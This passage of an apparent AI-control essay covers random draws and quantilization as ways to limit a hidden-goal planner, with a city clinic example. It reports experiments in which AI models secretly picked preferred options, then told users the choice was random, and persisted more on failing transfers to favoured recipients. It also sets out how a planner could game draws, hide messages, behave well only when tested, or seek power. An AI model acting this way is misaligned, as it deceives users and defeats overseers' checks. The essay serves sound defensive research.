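5. Draw a number that nobody could have predicted or influenced when the list closed.
6. Carry out the plan with that number, without drawing again.

The review comes before the draw because otherwise the reviewers would know which plan had won. A planner could then argue against any winner it disliked and get another draw each time it succeeded. A department that can read only five plans may be unable to review the whole list, but it can put the list in random order and read from the top until a plan passes. If half the plans deserve to pass, it will read two on average, and each plan that deserves to pass has the same chance of being chosen. This works only if the reviewers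 judge each plan without considering which one comes next.

Freezing the list stops the planner from changing it after the draw. Suppose the list has 1,000 plans, the random number is 7,213, and the rule is to divide by the length of the list and take the remainder. Plan 213 is selected. Without the freeze, the planner could then withdraw one of its own plans, leaving 999, and the same number would give 220. With two withdrawn, it would give 227. The planner could keep withdrawing plans until the rule selected one it preferred.

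Anyone who can ask for a second draw regains some choice over the plan. In the standard example, where the plans' values for the hidden goal follow a bell curve, a planner that can refuse the first result but must accept the second gains 0.40 standard deviations on average. The gain rises to about 1.0 with five refusals and about 1.3 with ten. The city may still need to drop a winning plan, for example if a site burns down. It should list the permitted grounds in advance and replace the plan with the next one in a random order it has already drawn.

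A planner can also get a redraw by making the winning plan fail. Betley and colleagues told AI models to send money to a given recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The number of attempts rose with how much the model had said it liked a donation to that recipient, with correlations of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42. If the planner also manages the construction, some winning plans may therefore run into more trouble than others, so the city would be safer giving that job to someone else.

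### Who writes the list

A draw removes only the choice among the plans on the list. If the clinic planner lists five of the 86 plans that use all four of the developer's sites, the developer gets four clinics whichever plan is drawn. In the standard example, a planner that lists its five favourites out of 1,000 approved plans gains 2.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.24 if it chose the plan itself. Even if it has to list 500 of the 1,000, it can leave out the half it likes least and gain 0.80. Its gain falls to zero only if the list is complete or someone else decides what goes on it.

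The planner can also pad the list with variants of a favourite plan. A standard form merges different wordings of one plan, but not plans that differ in some real but unimportant way, such as the layout of a car park. If 900 of the 1,000 entries are variants of the favourite, it wins 90% of draws, although every entry has the same chance. If the city merges all 900 into one entry, 101 entries remain and the favourite wins about 1% of draws. The merging has to be thorough, because if the city removes only nine in ten of the variants, 90 remain among 190 entries and the favourite still wins 47% of draws.

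Deciding which plans count as variants takes judgement. Two plans with five sites in common might seem nearly identical to the health department but quite different to people living near the sixth site. The city can avoid this question by drawing a source first and then one of that source's plans. With ten sources, each has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn and can't improve it by submitting more plans. If only one of the ten is biased, the average gain in the standard example is at most 0.32, but a bias shared by all ten would remove this protection.

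If the city has a formal model of the task, it may not need a submitted list. The plan-counting tool Planalyst can draw evenly from every plan that meets the written conditions, as long as the task is small enough.

A list can also carry more information than a single plan. There are about 10²⁰ ways to pick five plans from 28,000, so a planner that writes a list of five has 67 selection bits, compared with 14.8 when it submits one. If the city worries about hidden messages, software should review the plans and reveal only the winner.

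### When most approved plans are bad

Even with a complete list, a draw can go wrong if flawed plans outnumber good ones. This can easily happen because a flaw often frees a plan from a constraint. Suppose a clinic network needs flood walls, and only 30 plans that include them fit the budget. Leaving out the walls leaves more money for everything else, which allows many more combinations of sites, so 970 plans without walls also fit. If the reviewers overlook flooding and approve all 1,000 plans, a uniform draw will pick a flawed one 97% of the time.

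An honest planner that knew about the flooding would have picked one of the 30 good plans. The random draw removes this helpful influence as well as the harmful kind. In his 2010 post about getting answers from a hostile AI, paulfchristiano acknowledges a similar limit on his own scheme. Almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, he writes, in which case the hostile AI would not need to influence which cure people received.

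The city can check for this problem by studying a random sample of the approved plans much more closely than the ordinary review does. If it studies 20 and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the approved plans have a flaw that such a study would catch. If several are flawed, it should improve the review before drawing a plan. It could also use a score to leave out weaker plans, as quantilizers do.

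### Where the random number comes from

The city can use a public randomness service, a national lottery result or dice thrown in front of witnesses, as long as it names the source and the exact rule before the list closes. People who distrust every outside source can generate a number together. For example, three of them could each seal a number from 1 to 1,000 in an envelope, then open the envelopes, add the numbers, and subtract 1,000 until the result is between 1 and 1,000. If at least one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, every plan has the same chance, whatever the others wrote. But a person who can refuse to open an envelope after seeing the other numbers can choose between two outcomes, so all three should hand their envelopes to someone else before any are opened.

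Converting the random number to a plan can also introduce a bias. Ten coin tosses give one of 1,024 numbers, 24 more than a list of 1,000 plans needs. If the extra numbers are assigned to the first 24 plans, those plans are twice as likely to be chosen as the others. Repeating all ten tosses whenever an extra number comes up removes the bias. This doesn't give anyone a choice, because the rule is fixed in advance and the extra numbers don't correspond to any plan.

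### Asking the planner to pick at random

A seemingly simpler option is to tell the planner to choose one of the approved plans at random. Betley and colleagues tested how well AI models follow this kind of instruction. They listed 100 activities for friends spending a weekend in Los Angeles, from hiking in a state park to hunting. Each model rated each activity 20 times on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the researchers gave the model two activities at a time and asked it to pick one completely at random for the group. They did this with 10,000 pairs, then calculated the correlation between an activity's average rating and how often the model picked it.

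The test had three versions. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, it could read a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and in the third, it could flip a fair coin. The table shows results with the models set to reason at length.

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
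| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

A truly random pick would give a correlation near zero. Without tools, all four models tended to pick the activities they had rated highly. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.82 means that its ratings were a good guide to which activities it picked more often, not that it picked its favourite 82% of the time. With a coin, none of the correlations differed clearly from zero. More reasoning generally reduced the bias, and the two Claude models showed none at their highest reasoning setting.

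When using the clock, the models often read the time first and then chose the rule for interpreting it. The clock should have worked as well as the coin if they had chosen the rule first, for example that an even last digit means the first activity. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, the last digit was even, and it decided that even meant Mount Baldy. In another, the same rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again. Occasionally a model stated a rule before reading the time and changed it afterwards.

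A planner could gain a lot this way when there are more options. If it sees the random number first and has five plausible ways of turning that number into one of the 1,000 plans, it can take the best of five results, which gains it 1.16 standard deviations on average. The coin probably worked better because heads for the first option and tails for the second is such an obvious rule that the models had little room to choose another, and there is no equally obvious rule for 1,000 plans.

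The models rarely disclosed any of this. In their summarised reasoning, they mostly described the pick as random or noted that a language model can't be perfectly random. They were less honest in their final answers than in their reasoning. Betley and colleagues found many cases where a model deliberately chose an option in its reasoning and then told the user that the choice was random.

The models may have been trying to protect the users, for example by steering them away from risky activities. To test this, the researchers also asked the models to rate how good each activity would be for the user. The models' own preferences usually predicted their picks better than these ratings did, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out a protective motive, and that motive explained Claude Opus 4.8's picks better. The motive makes little difference to the city, because a planner that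 secretly picks whatever it thinks is best for the residents has still made the choice that the draw was supposed to take away.

### Language models as dice

Models also do badly at random selection when they have no apparent stake in the result. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for samples from 15 probability distributions, from a biased coin to the bell curve. When each of 1,000 samples came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test for every distribution. When models wrote all 1,000 samples in one response, which let them adjust later numbers to balance earlier ones, the median model passed only 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), models asked for a random number still favour 7, and their random sequences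 repeat values too rarely.

These failures can help an adversary. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, A to D, with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the patrol inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. Against a perfectly random patrol, this attack succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models inspected the servers so unevenly that this attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in about 70% of requests and server D in about 0.1%.

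If a city let a model that favours the third of four options draw the winning plan, whoever orders the list could influence the result by putting a favourite third. In another test by Gu and colleagues, changing the order of five options changed which ones a model preferred. Adjusting the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words didn't fix the problem. In two families of open models, the versions before final training chose digits much more evenly, so the training that makes models useful assistants may make them worse at choosing at random.

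Gu and colleagues found that letting Gemini models write and run code helped, with some complications. The models called an ordinary random number generator but usually didn't set its starting value, called a seed. The system running the code seems to have started from the same seed every time, so the models kept getting the same result. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time fixed this for those that followed the instruction reliably, though requests made at almost the same moment could still give related numbers. The most dependable method was to supply a random number in the request and ask the model to convert it into a choice. All but the smallest models could do this for a list of equally likely options. But a city that already has a random number can convert it with a line of ordinary code, without involving the planner.

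Some researchers are trying to get better randomness from the models themselves. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models to write random strings from 95 characters. All six favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. The researchers then had models write two strings and compare them character by character, recording a 1 whenever the first string's character came later in the character order. If both strings have the same bias, either is equally likely to have the later character, so much of the bias cancels. This method came closest to the intended distribution in 24 of 25 tests. It could help an honest planner, but a planner with a hidden goal can write both strings to produce the result it wants.

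### Sets too large to list

If there are too many approved plans to list, the city can add random constraints until only one or two plans satisfy them all. paulfchristiano suggested this as a faster way to extract an answer from a hostile AI.

The city can make such a constraint by writing every plan in a standard form as a string of 0s and 1s. It tosses a coin for each position to decide whether that position counts, then tosses once more to decide whether the counted positions must contain an even or an odd number of 1s. Suppose the first, third and fourth positions count. The plan 0110 has 0, 1 and 0 in those positions, which is one 1, so it survives only if the required number is odd. Every plan, good or bad, has a one-in-two chance of surviving each constraint.

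Each constraint therefore halves the number of plans on average. Starting from 1,024 plans, one constraint leaves an average of 512, two leave 256, and ten leave one. Reducing N plans to an average of one takes about log₂ N constraints. The actual number left varies. If each plan's survival were independent of the others, ten constraints would leave exactly one of the 1,024 plans 37% of the time, none 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

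The city can ensure that at least one plan remains by using the largest number of constraints that some plan still satisfies. Under the same assumption, this leaves one plan about 72% of the time, two plans 18%, and three or more 10%. A planner that chose freely among the remaining plans would gain only about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and a tie-breaking rule would remove that gain.

The city can find the right number of constraints by binary search. A clinic plan takes 30 binary digits (five for each of six sites), so the number is very likely to be between 0 and 30. The city first asks whether any approved plan satisfies the first 16 constraints. With 1,024 approved plans, the answer will almost certainly be no. It then tries 8, and if some plan satisfies those, it tries 12, and so on. Five questions are enough. For a proof a trillion digits long, the 2010 scheme uses one such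 search to find the length and another to find the number of constraints. Each takes about 40 questions, which gives the scheme's total of 80.

The method relies on three things:

- **The review software.** Nobody can read every plan, so software has to decide which ones pass, and a typical passing plan has to be acceptable.
- **The random constraints.** The city must fix the standard form before anyone knows them. If a plan has many possible descriptions, it has many chances to survive.
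- **The planner's claims that no plan survives.** With 1,024 solutions, a planner might falsely claim that nothing satisfies six constraints. The city would then stop at five, leaving about 32 plans for the planner to choose from, which gains it about 2.1 standard deviations.

The last problem made the original scheme fail, and a proof of each "no" would solve it. A rough count of the approved plans can also limit how much the planner can lie. The clinic city has nearly 28,000 passing plans, so 12 constraints should leave about seven. If plans survive independently, the chance that none is left is about one in a thousand. The city can therefore require a plan that satisfies all 12 constraints and treat anything else as a failure. In a bell-curve example with 28,000 plans, this cuts the planner's average gain from about 4.1 standard deviations to 1.35. The city could also give several planners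 the same ordered list of constraints and accept the plan that satisfies the most before failing one.

Random constraints also make the search harder for an honest planner. Changing one digit of a plan can change whether it satisfies a constraint, so the planner can't reach a solution by gradual improvement. A planner that generated passing plans at random would need about 4,096, on average, to find one that satisfied 12 constraints.

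### Lotteries for research grants

Some research funders already draw lots among proposals that pass review. The Swiss National Science Foundation does so sparingly. Since 2021 it has been able to draw lots if the money runs out partway through a group of proposals of the same quality, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier trial with 134 applications for junior fellowships. The panels sent only eight to a lottery, which funded four. Using the reviewers' scores without panel discussions would have produced more ties and sent 19 or 23 applications to a lottery, depending on the number of reviewers.

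The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, goes much further. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked whether applications for small research grants meet a quality threshold, and a lottery has chosen among those that do. About 60% pass, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed again, roughly one in three applications in the lottery won a grant.

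The lottery also seems to have changed who applies. Applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) estimate in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?* that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, using two of the academy's fellowship schemes to help separate its effect from other changes. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that unsuccessful applicants were more comfortable telling their universities that they had passed the quality test and lost the lottery, though his evidence was anecdotal.

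A lottery can't correct a bias in the review that comes before it. NERC (2025), the British funder of environmental science, examined a scheme that funds the top-rated proposals outright and draws lots among the next tier. Applicants who were male, white or had declared no disability had higher success rates before and after the lottery was introduced. The gaps were somewhat smaller with the lottery, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and depended partly on which proposals happened to win. NERC calculated that even a draw among all the proposals rated fundable would have done little to close the gaps. Similarly, if the health department's reviewers were stricter with plans that avoid the developer's land, a fair draw would still favour the developer.

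## Quantilization: sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

A uniform draw gives the city a typical plan, and probably a flawed one if most approved plans share a flaw. A quantilizer addresses both problems by drawing only from the best-scoring part of a trusted source of plans. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises its score.

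### How a quantilizer selects a plan

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives each plan x a probability γ(x), as well as a fixed score and a fraction q. It ranks the plans from best score to worst and goes down the ranking until the plans so far have a total probability of q. Then it draws one of those plans, with odds in proportion to γ. A plan in the kept part therefore has the probability

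Q(x) = γ(x) / q

and every other plan has a probability of zero. If the last plan only partly fits under the cut-off, it gets whatever probability remains.

Suppose a city knows how often careful people would propose each of five plans.

| Plan | Score | How often people propose it | Chance at q = 0.5 | Chance at q = 0.1 | Chance at q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
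| 2 | 90 | 8% | 16% | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches strict maximisation. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the method as something between imitating demonstrations and optimising a proxy.

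If several plans tie at the cut-off, the definition in Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ, so nobody has to choose an order for them.

For a real task, nobody can list every plan with its probability, but the city can work from a sample:

1. Draw N plans independently from the base distribution.
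2. Score each one by the fixed score.
3. Keep the best qN.
4. Draw one of those, each with the same chance.

With N = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the city scores 1,000 plans and draws one of the best 100. If reviewers reject some of the 1,000, the city should move them to the bottom of the ranking instead of deleting them. If it deleted half the plans, the best tenth of the rest would be only 50 plans, so the true q would be 0.05.

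### Why the expected cost rises at most 1/q times

Let c(x) be the harm that plan x would do in ways the score doesn't measure. It can be any quantity that is never negative. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution, so Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every plan. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x) c(x)

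The left side is the expected cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing a plan directly from the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times as high, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times as high. This bound holds even if the city doesn't know what the cost is or has never thought of it.

The sampled version has the same upper limit on a plan's probability. Among N samples, plan x appears Nγ(x) times on average. Each copy in the top qN has a one in qN chance of being chosen, so the plan's total chance is at most Nγ(x)/(qN) = γ(x)/q.

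Suppose one plan in 1,000 in the base distribution exploits the score, for example by relying on a footbridge that the road map lists as a road. If each such plan has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the chance of selecting an exploit. That chance is at most 1% with q = 0.1 and at most 10% with q = 0.01. With q = 0.001 the limit is 100%, which is no protection. The chance reaches these limits if every exploit outscores every other plan, and in that case choosing the highest-scoring plan would always select an exploit.

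By the same argument, if a planner takes the best of N samples (best-of-N), its expected harm is at most N times that of the base distribution. This limit loosens as N grows, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that with larger N, the selected candidates more often have scores that are too optimistic.

### The best score for a given limit

Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. Suppose the city knows only that the hidden cost is never negative, and wants its expected cost to be at most ten times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost turns out to be. Then no plan can be more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, because a cost that fell on that plan alone would break the limit. To get the highest expected score under these caps, the city would raise the probability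 of the best-scoring plan to its cap, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does.

Other ways of staying close to the base distribution may not offer this guarantee. For example, the city could subtract a penalty from the score of every unusual plan and then choose the plan with the highest score. This method still selects the same plan every time, and if that plan has a one in a million chance under the base distribution, the method makes it a million times more likely.

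A city that knows more about its errors can do better than a quantilizer. If it has good reason to think the top 0.1% of scores are mostly data mistakes, it can skip those and draw from the rest of the top 10%. This raises the general limit only slightly, from 10 to 10.1. But if the mistakes are spread throughout the top 10%, the city gives up some of its best plans without any benefit.

### A hidden goal as the cost

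The bound also applies when the cost function measures how much a plan serves the planner's hidden goal. Suppose the base distribution gives every passing clinic plan the same probability. One in 323 of those plans uses all four of the developer's sites, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects such a plan at most 3.1% of the time.

The bound is much less useful for common outcomes. A passing plan includes 1.2 of the developer's sites on average, so the bound is ten times that, or 12, but no plan can include more than four. A direct calculation gives a better limit of 2.6, which is the average if the top tenth are the plans with the most developer sites. If the score is unrelated to who owns the land, the average stays at 1.2.

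This protection works fully only if the planner cannot control the base distribution, the score or the draw.

If the planner supplies the base distribution, the bound is worthless, because it compares the result with plans that the planner already chose.

If the planner controls the score, the bound still holds, because the proof does not depend on the score. But the planner can use all the influence the bound allows by giving its favourite plans the highest scores. In the standard example of 1,000 plans with q = 0.1, this gains it 1.75 standard deviations on its hidden goal, whereas a score unrelated to that goal gains it nothing. The score, like a candidate list, must also be final before the draw.

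If the planner picks its favourite from the kept plans, the limit of 1/q no longer applies. Picking from the best 100 of the 1,000 gains the planner 2.51 standard deviations. The planner can select a rare plan that appears only once among the 1,000 samples, so the plan's probability can be multiplied by nearly 1,000 instead of 10. If the planner picks from a complete list of plans instead of a sample, the increase has no limit.

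With all three outside its control, the planner has little left to do. The city can still get some benefit from it by giving its proposals a small, fixed share of the base distribution. With a 1% share and q = 0.1, the planner's proposals will win at most 10% of the time, however high they score. Submitting many variants, which can dominate a uniform draw, doesn't increase that share. But the 10% limit also applies when the planner finds a far better plan than anyone else.

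### Where a trusted distribution could come from

The most obvious source is people. The city could ask 200 experienced health planners for five proposals each and use the 1,000 results as its sample. If the planners would all overlook the same problem, such as flooding, the base distribution will contain plans with that problem. Quantilization also multiplies the influence of anyone who infiltrates the group. If the developer's friends write 1% of the proposals and know how to score well, their proposals can be chosen up to 10% of the time at q = 0.1.

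People who know how proposals will be scored may also write them to suit the score. The base distribution then consists of plans that people have already optimised, so exploits may be much more common than in ordinary proposals. The city can avoid this by fixing the scoring rule in a sealed document and opening it after the proposals are in. A harder problem is that the health planners may use AI systems to write their proposals. If many of them use the untrusted planner, it is effectively supplying the base distribution.

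Human proposals are expensive, so another option is to train a generative model on them and sample from that. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and an imitation model could estimate those weights. The estimates are likely to be worst for rare plans, which matter most here. Suppose people propose a disastrous plan one time in 100,000, but the model proposes one one time in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the maximum probability of selecting such a plan rises from 0.1% to 10%, even though the model would look almost perfect in ordinary use.

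The instructions given to the model matter too. If they ask for the plan a careful official would write, the model may produce one by somebody who only thinks he is careful. Asking for the plan a genius would write moves the model away from ordinary human behaviour, which carries some of the same risks as lowering q. Further training to earn high ratings can also move it away from the human proposals it first learned from. If the model is itself the untrusted planner, it could imitate people faithfully when it detects a test and favour the developer the rest of the time.

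The city can inspect random samples from the base distribution, as it can with approved plans, but it needs far more samples. After n samples with no bad plan, it can be 95% confident that bad plans make up less than about 3/n of the distribution. A quantilizer may select bad plans up to 1/q times as often as the base distribution produces them. So after 3,000 clean samples, the city can be 95% confident that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will select a bad plan less than about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 30,000 clean samples.

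Sampling also becomes slow when q is very small. Finding a plan in the top millionth takes about a million samples on average, and scoring each one may require a long simulation. A system trained to find such plans directly would be faster, but ordinary training for a high score produces a maximiser. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

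### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of AI agents, gives a rule for choosing q. Suppose the score overstates the value of plans from the base distribution by c on average, and the city will accept an average overstatement of r. The quantilizer can multiply the overstatement by at most 1/q, so the city should set q = c/r. If predicted travel times are 3 seconds too optimistic on average and the city can accept 30 seconds, q should be 0.1. The essay notes that it is unclear how to estimate c or decide on r.

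If the city can estimate c, it can also look for the value of q that gives the best guarantee. The guarantee is the average score of the kept plans minus the largest possible expected cost. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the hidden cost averages 0.01 standard deviations in the base distribution.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
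| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.6 |

The best q here is close to 0.03. If the hidden cost is ten times as high, the best q is about 0.2, and the guarantee falls to 0.9. A city that is unsure about the cost should therefore lean towards a larger q. Going from 0.03 to 0.1 lowers the guarantee by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from 0.03 to 0.001 could be ruinous. If all the plans score nearly the same, there is little reason to set q below 1, because a smaller q adds risk and hardly improves the score.

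The city should choose q before it sees any scores, and it shouldn't leave the choice to the planner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. Until someone answers that question, an agent that can lower q can loosen its own limit.

### Whole plans and separate steps

The bound applies to one draw. If the city quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factors multiply. Five steps at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan once at q = 0.1 makes any sequence at most ten times as likely.

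Suppose the city's patient-records system needs five contracts, with ten bids for each, and a trusted buyer would be equally likely to accept any bid. One company bids for all five. Under the base distribution, its chance of winning them all is one in 100,000. If its bid has the best score each time, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of the bids at each step will give it all five contracts, and the company will control the whole system. If the city instead quantilizes over complete sets of five bids, one for each contract, the company's chance of winning them all is at most one in 10,000.

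Separate steps are less of a problem when the harms add up. If the only harm is the number of contracts the company wins, the average rises from 0.5 under the base distribution to 5, the same tenfold increase as with a single draw. The factor of 100,000 appears only when the harm depends on the combination of contracts. Control over a whole system is that kind of harm, and each contract can look harmless on its own.

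A city that quantilizes five steps separately would have to keep the top 63% of the options at each step to hold the overall factor to ten. If the steps have independent bell-curve scores, this yields a total of about 3.0 standard deviations of a single step's score. Quantilizing the whole plan at q = 0.1 yields about 3.9 under the same tenfold limit. But the city then has to plan every step in advance, including what it will do if a contractor goes bankrupt, and the base distribution has to cover such complete plans. The same problem arises between projects. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

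### Unmeasured harm and unmeasured benefit

A quantilizer can multiply the risks in its base distribution by up to 1/q. If one careful proposal in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a disastrous plan as often as one time in 100. For a clinic network, review should catch most such plans, and an undetected mistake would probably be survivable. That risk is far too high for a task where a single failure could kill millions, and the city might have to use q = 1 or not attempt the task.

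The bound also assumes that the effects missing from the score are never beneficial. Suppose that one ordinary plan in ten would unexpectedly save 50 lives, and another one in ten would unexpectedly kill 50 people. A plan drawn from the base distribution does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could keep only the harmful tenth and kill 50 people every time. This is within the bound, because the harmful plans cause an average of 5 deaths per draw from the base distribution, and the bound allows ten times that. The bound leaves out the benefits that offset the harm in the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges this weakness for settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

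This happens only if plans with high scores also tend to do more of the unmeasured harm. If score and harm are unrelated, the harms and benefits still balance on average in the top tenth. In practice, they could easily be related, for instance if plans score well because they cut spending on something the score ignores.

Whether to quantilize depends on a plan's possible unmeasured effects. If they could be extremely beneficial but the harm can't exceed a small known amount, the city might as well take the best-scoring plan. If both the benefits and the harms could be enormous, only q = 1, which samples from the whole base distribution, preserves that distribution's average. Quantilizing fits best when the score and the base distribution together capture nearly everything good about a plan and the main danger is an unmeasured harm.

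### Turning q down too far

*Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting q can seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. Gans's three-output example shows how this can happen. Output C has the highest reward, but the model rarely produces it and it is usually unacceptable.

| q | Chance of selecting C | Average chance of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 74% |
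| 0.5 | 4% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 40% |

As q is lowered from 0.5 to 0.02, the average reward keeps rising, from 0.621 to 0.64, while the true quality falls by more than half. Someone who watched only the reward would miss this decline. The city can lower q in stages and have people judge the selected plans at each stage, which would reveal the decline in this example. This works less well for disasters that are too rare to appear in the tests or that take years to become visible.

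Some theoretical work supports stopping partway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent maximising an imperfect objective can avoid catastrophe only if the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is impossible. In the paper's example of a coding agent, this could come to millions or billions of terabytes. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the values of others. An extension relaxes this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value.

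Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information people can supply, some objective within that limit, optimised to a suitable degree, does better than acting without any information. The proof gives no way to find that degree.

Their method also differs a little from a quantilizer. It lets an agent move away from a base distribution but penalizes the average distance, measured by KL divergence. This average can stay small even when a rare plan becomes much more likely. Raising one plan from a one in a million chance to 1% moves the distribution by only 0.12 bits, though the plan is now 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 moves the distribution by 3.3 bits but never makes any plan more than ten times as likely. The quantilizer is therefore safer if the main worry is a particular rare disaster.

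### Is the method too weak to be useful?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the general idea of making agents optimise less strongly. It predicts that this would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because the restriction applies to all of the agent's planning and not just to the harmful part. A blog post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that quantilizing takes a lot of computing for the advantage it brings.

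The post is right that quantilizing doesn't make the base distribution safer, but a city that would otherwise take the best-scoring plan should compare the quantilizer with that choice. If exploits make up one plan in 1,000 and have the highest scores, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has a 1% chance of selecting one, while taking the best-scoring plan almost certainly selects one. For clinic planning, a plan in the top tenth of what experts would propose may be all the city needs. DeepMind's objection is stronger for tasks that people can't do. If careful people would come up with a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer would need q to be about one in a billion to find it reliably, and its cost limit would then be a billion times the base cost, which is too high to offer much of a guarantee.

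### Successor systems and power

*Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization if it modifies itself or builds other agents. A plan to build a score-maximising system and follow its recommendations could well get a high score.

MIRI replies that this depends on the base distribution. An agent that only has to find a good enough plan can do so by building a maximiser, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects such a plan at most ten times as often as the base distribution does. If careful people would hand the job to a maximiser one time in 10,000, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in 1,000. This reply was more convincing in 2016 than it is now, because people routinely delegate work to AI agents, and a model trained on their recent behaviour would learn to do the same. The city can still reject any plan that leaves later decisions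 to an unrestricted AI system. Reviewers would then only have to recognise delegation, which is easier than judging everything the other system might do.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises a different concern. For most goals, agents tend to choose options that keep many outcomes available, and staying alive and gaining power usually do that. In an example from the video game Pac-Man, going left means death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. If a set of preferences makes death the best outcome, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes survival best. So among the possible rearrangements of any set of preferences, at least twice as many favour survival as favour death.

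Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency to seek power doesn't require an agent to maximise. It also appears in agents that accept anything above a threshold, agents that take the best of a few random options, and quantilizers. This seems to undermine the hope that milder optimisation would avoid power-seeking.

However, the result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution over outcomes. If 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes require the agent to gain power, a uniform distribution already gives power-seeking a probability of 99.9%, so the base distribution is itself unsafe. With a base distribution of human plans in which one in 100,000 involves seizing power, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would select such a plan at most 0.1% of the time. The result doesn't contradict this bound because it doesn't cover that kind of base distribution.

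A uniform distribution can also have very different effects depending on what it covers. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Marklund and colleagues similarly note that a humanoid robot falls over if an untrained network controls its joints, whereas a superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal could rearrange the world disastrously. A city that makes its base distribution uniform over all possible results, on the grounds that this favours nobody, is closer to pursuing a random goal than to making random movements.

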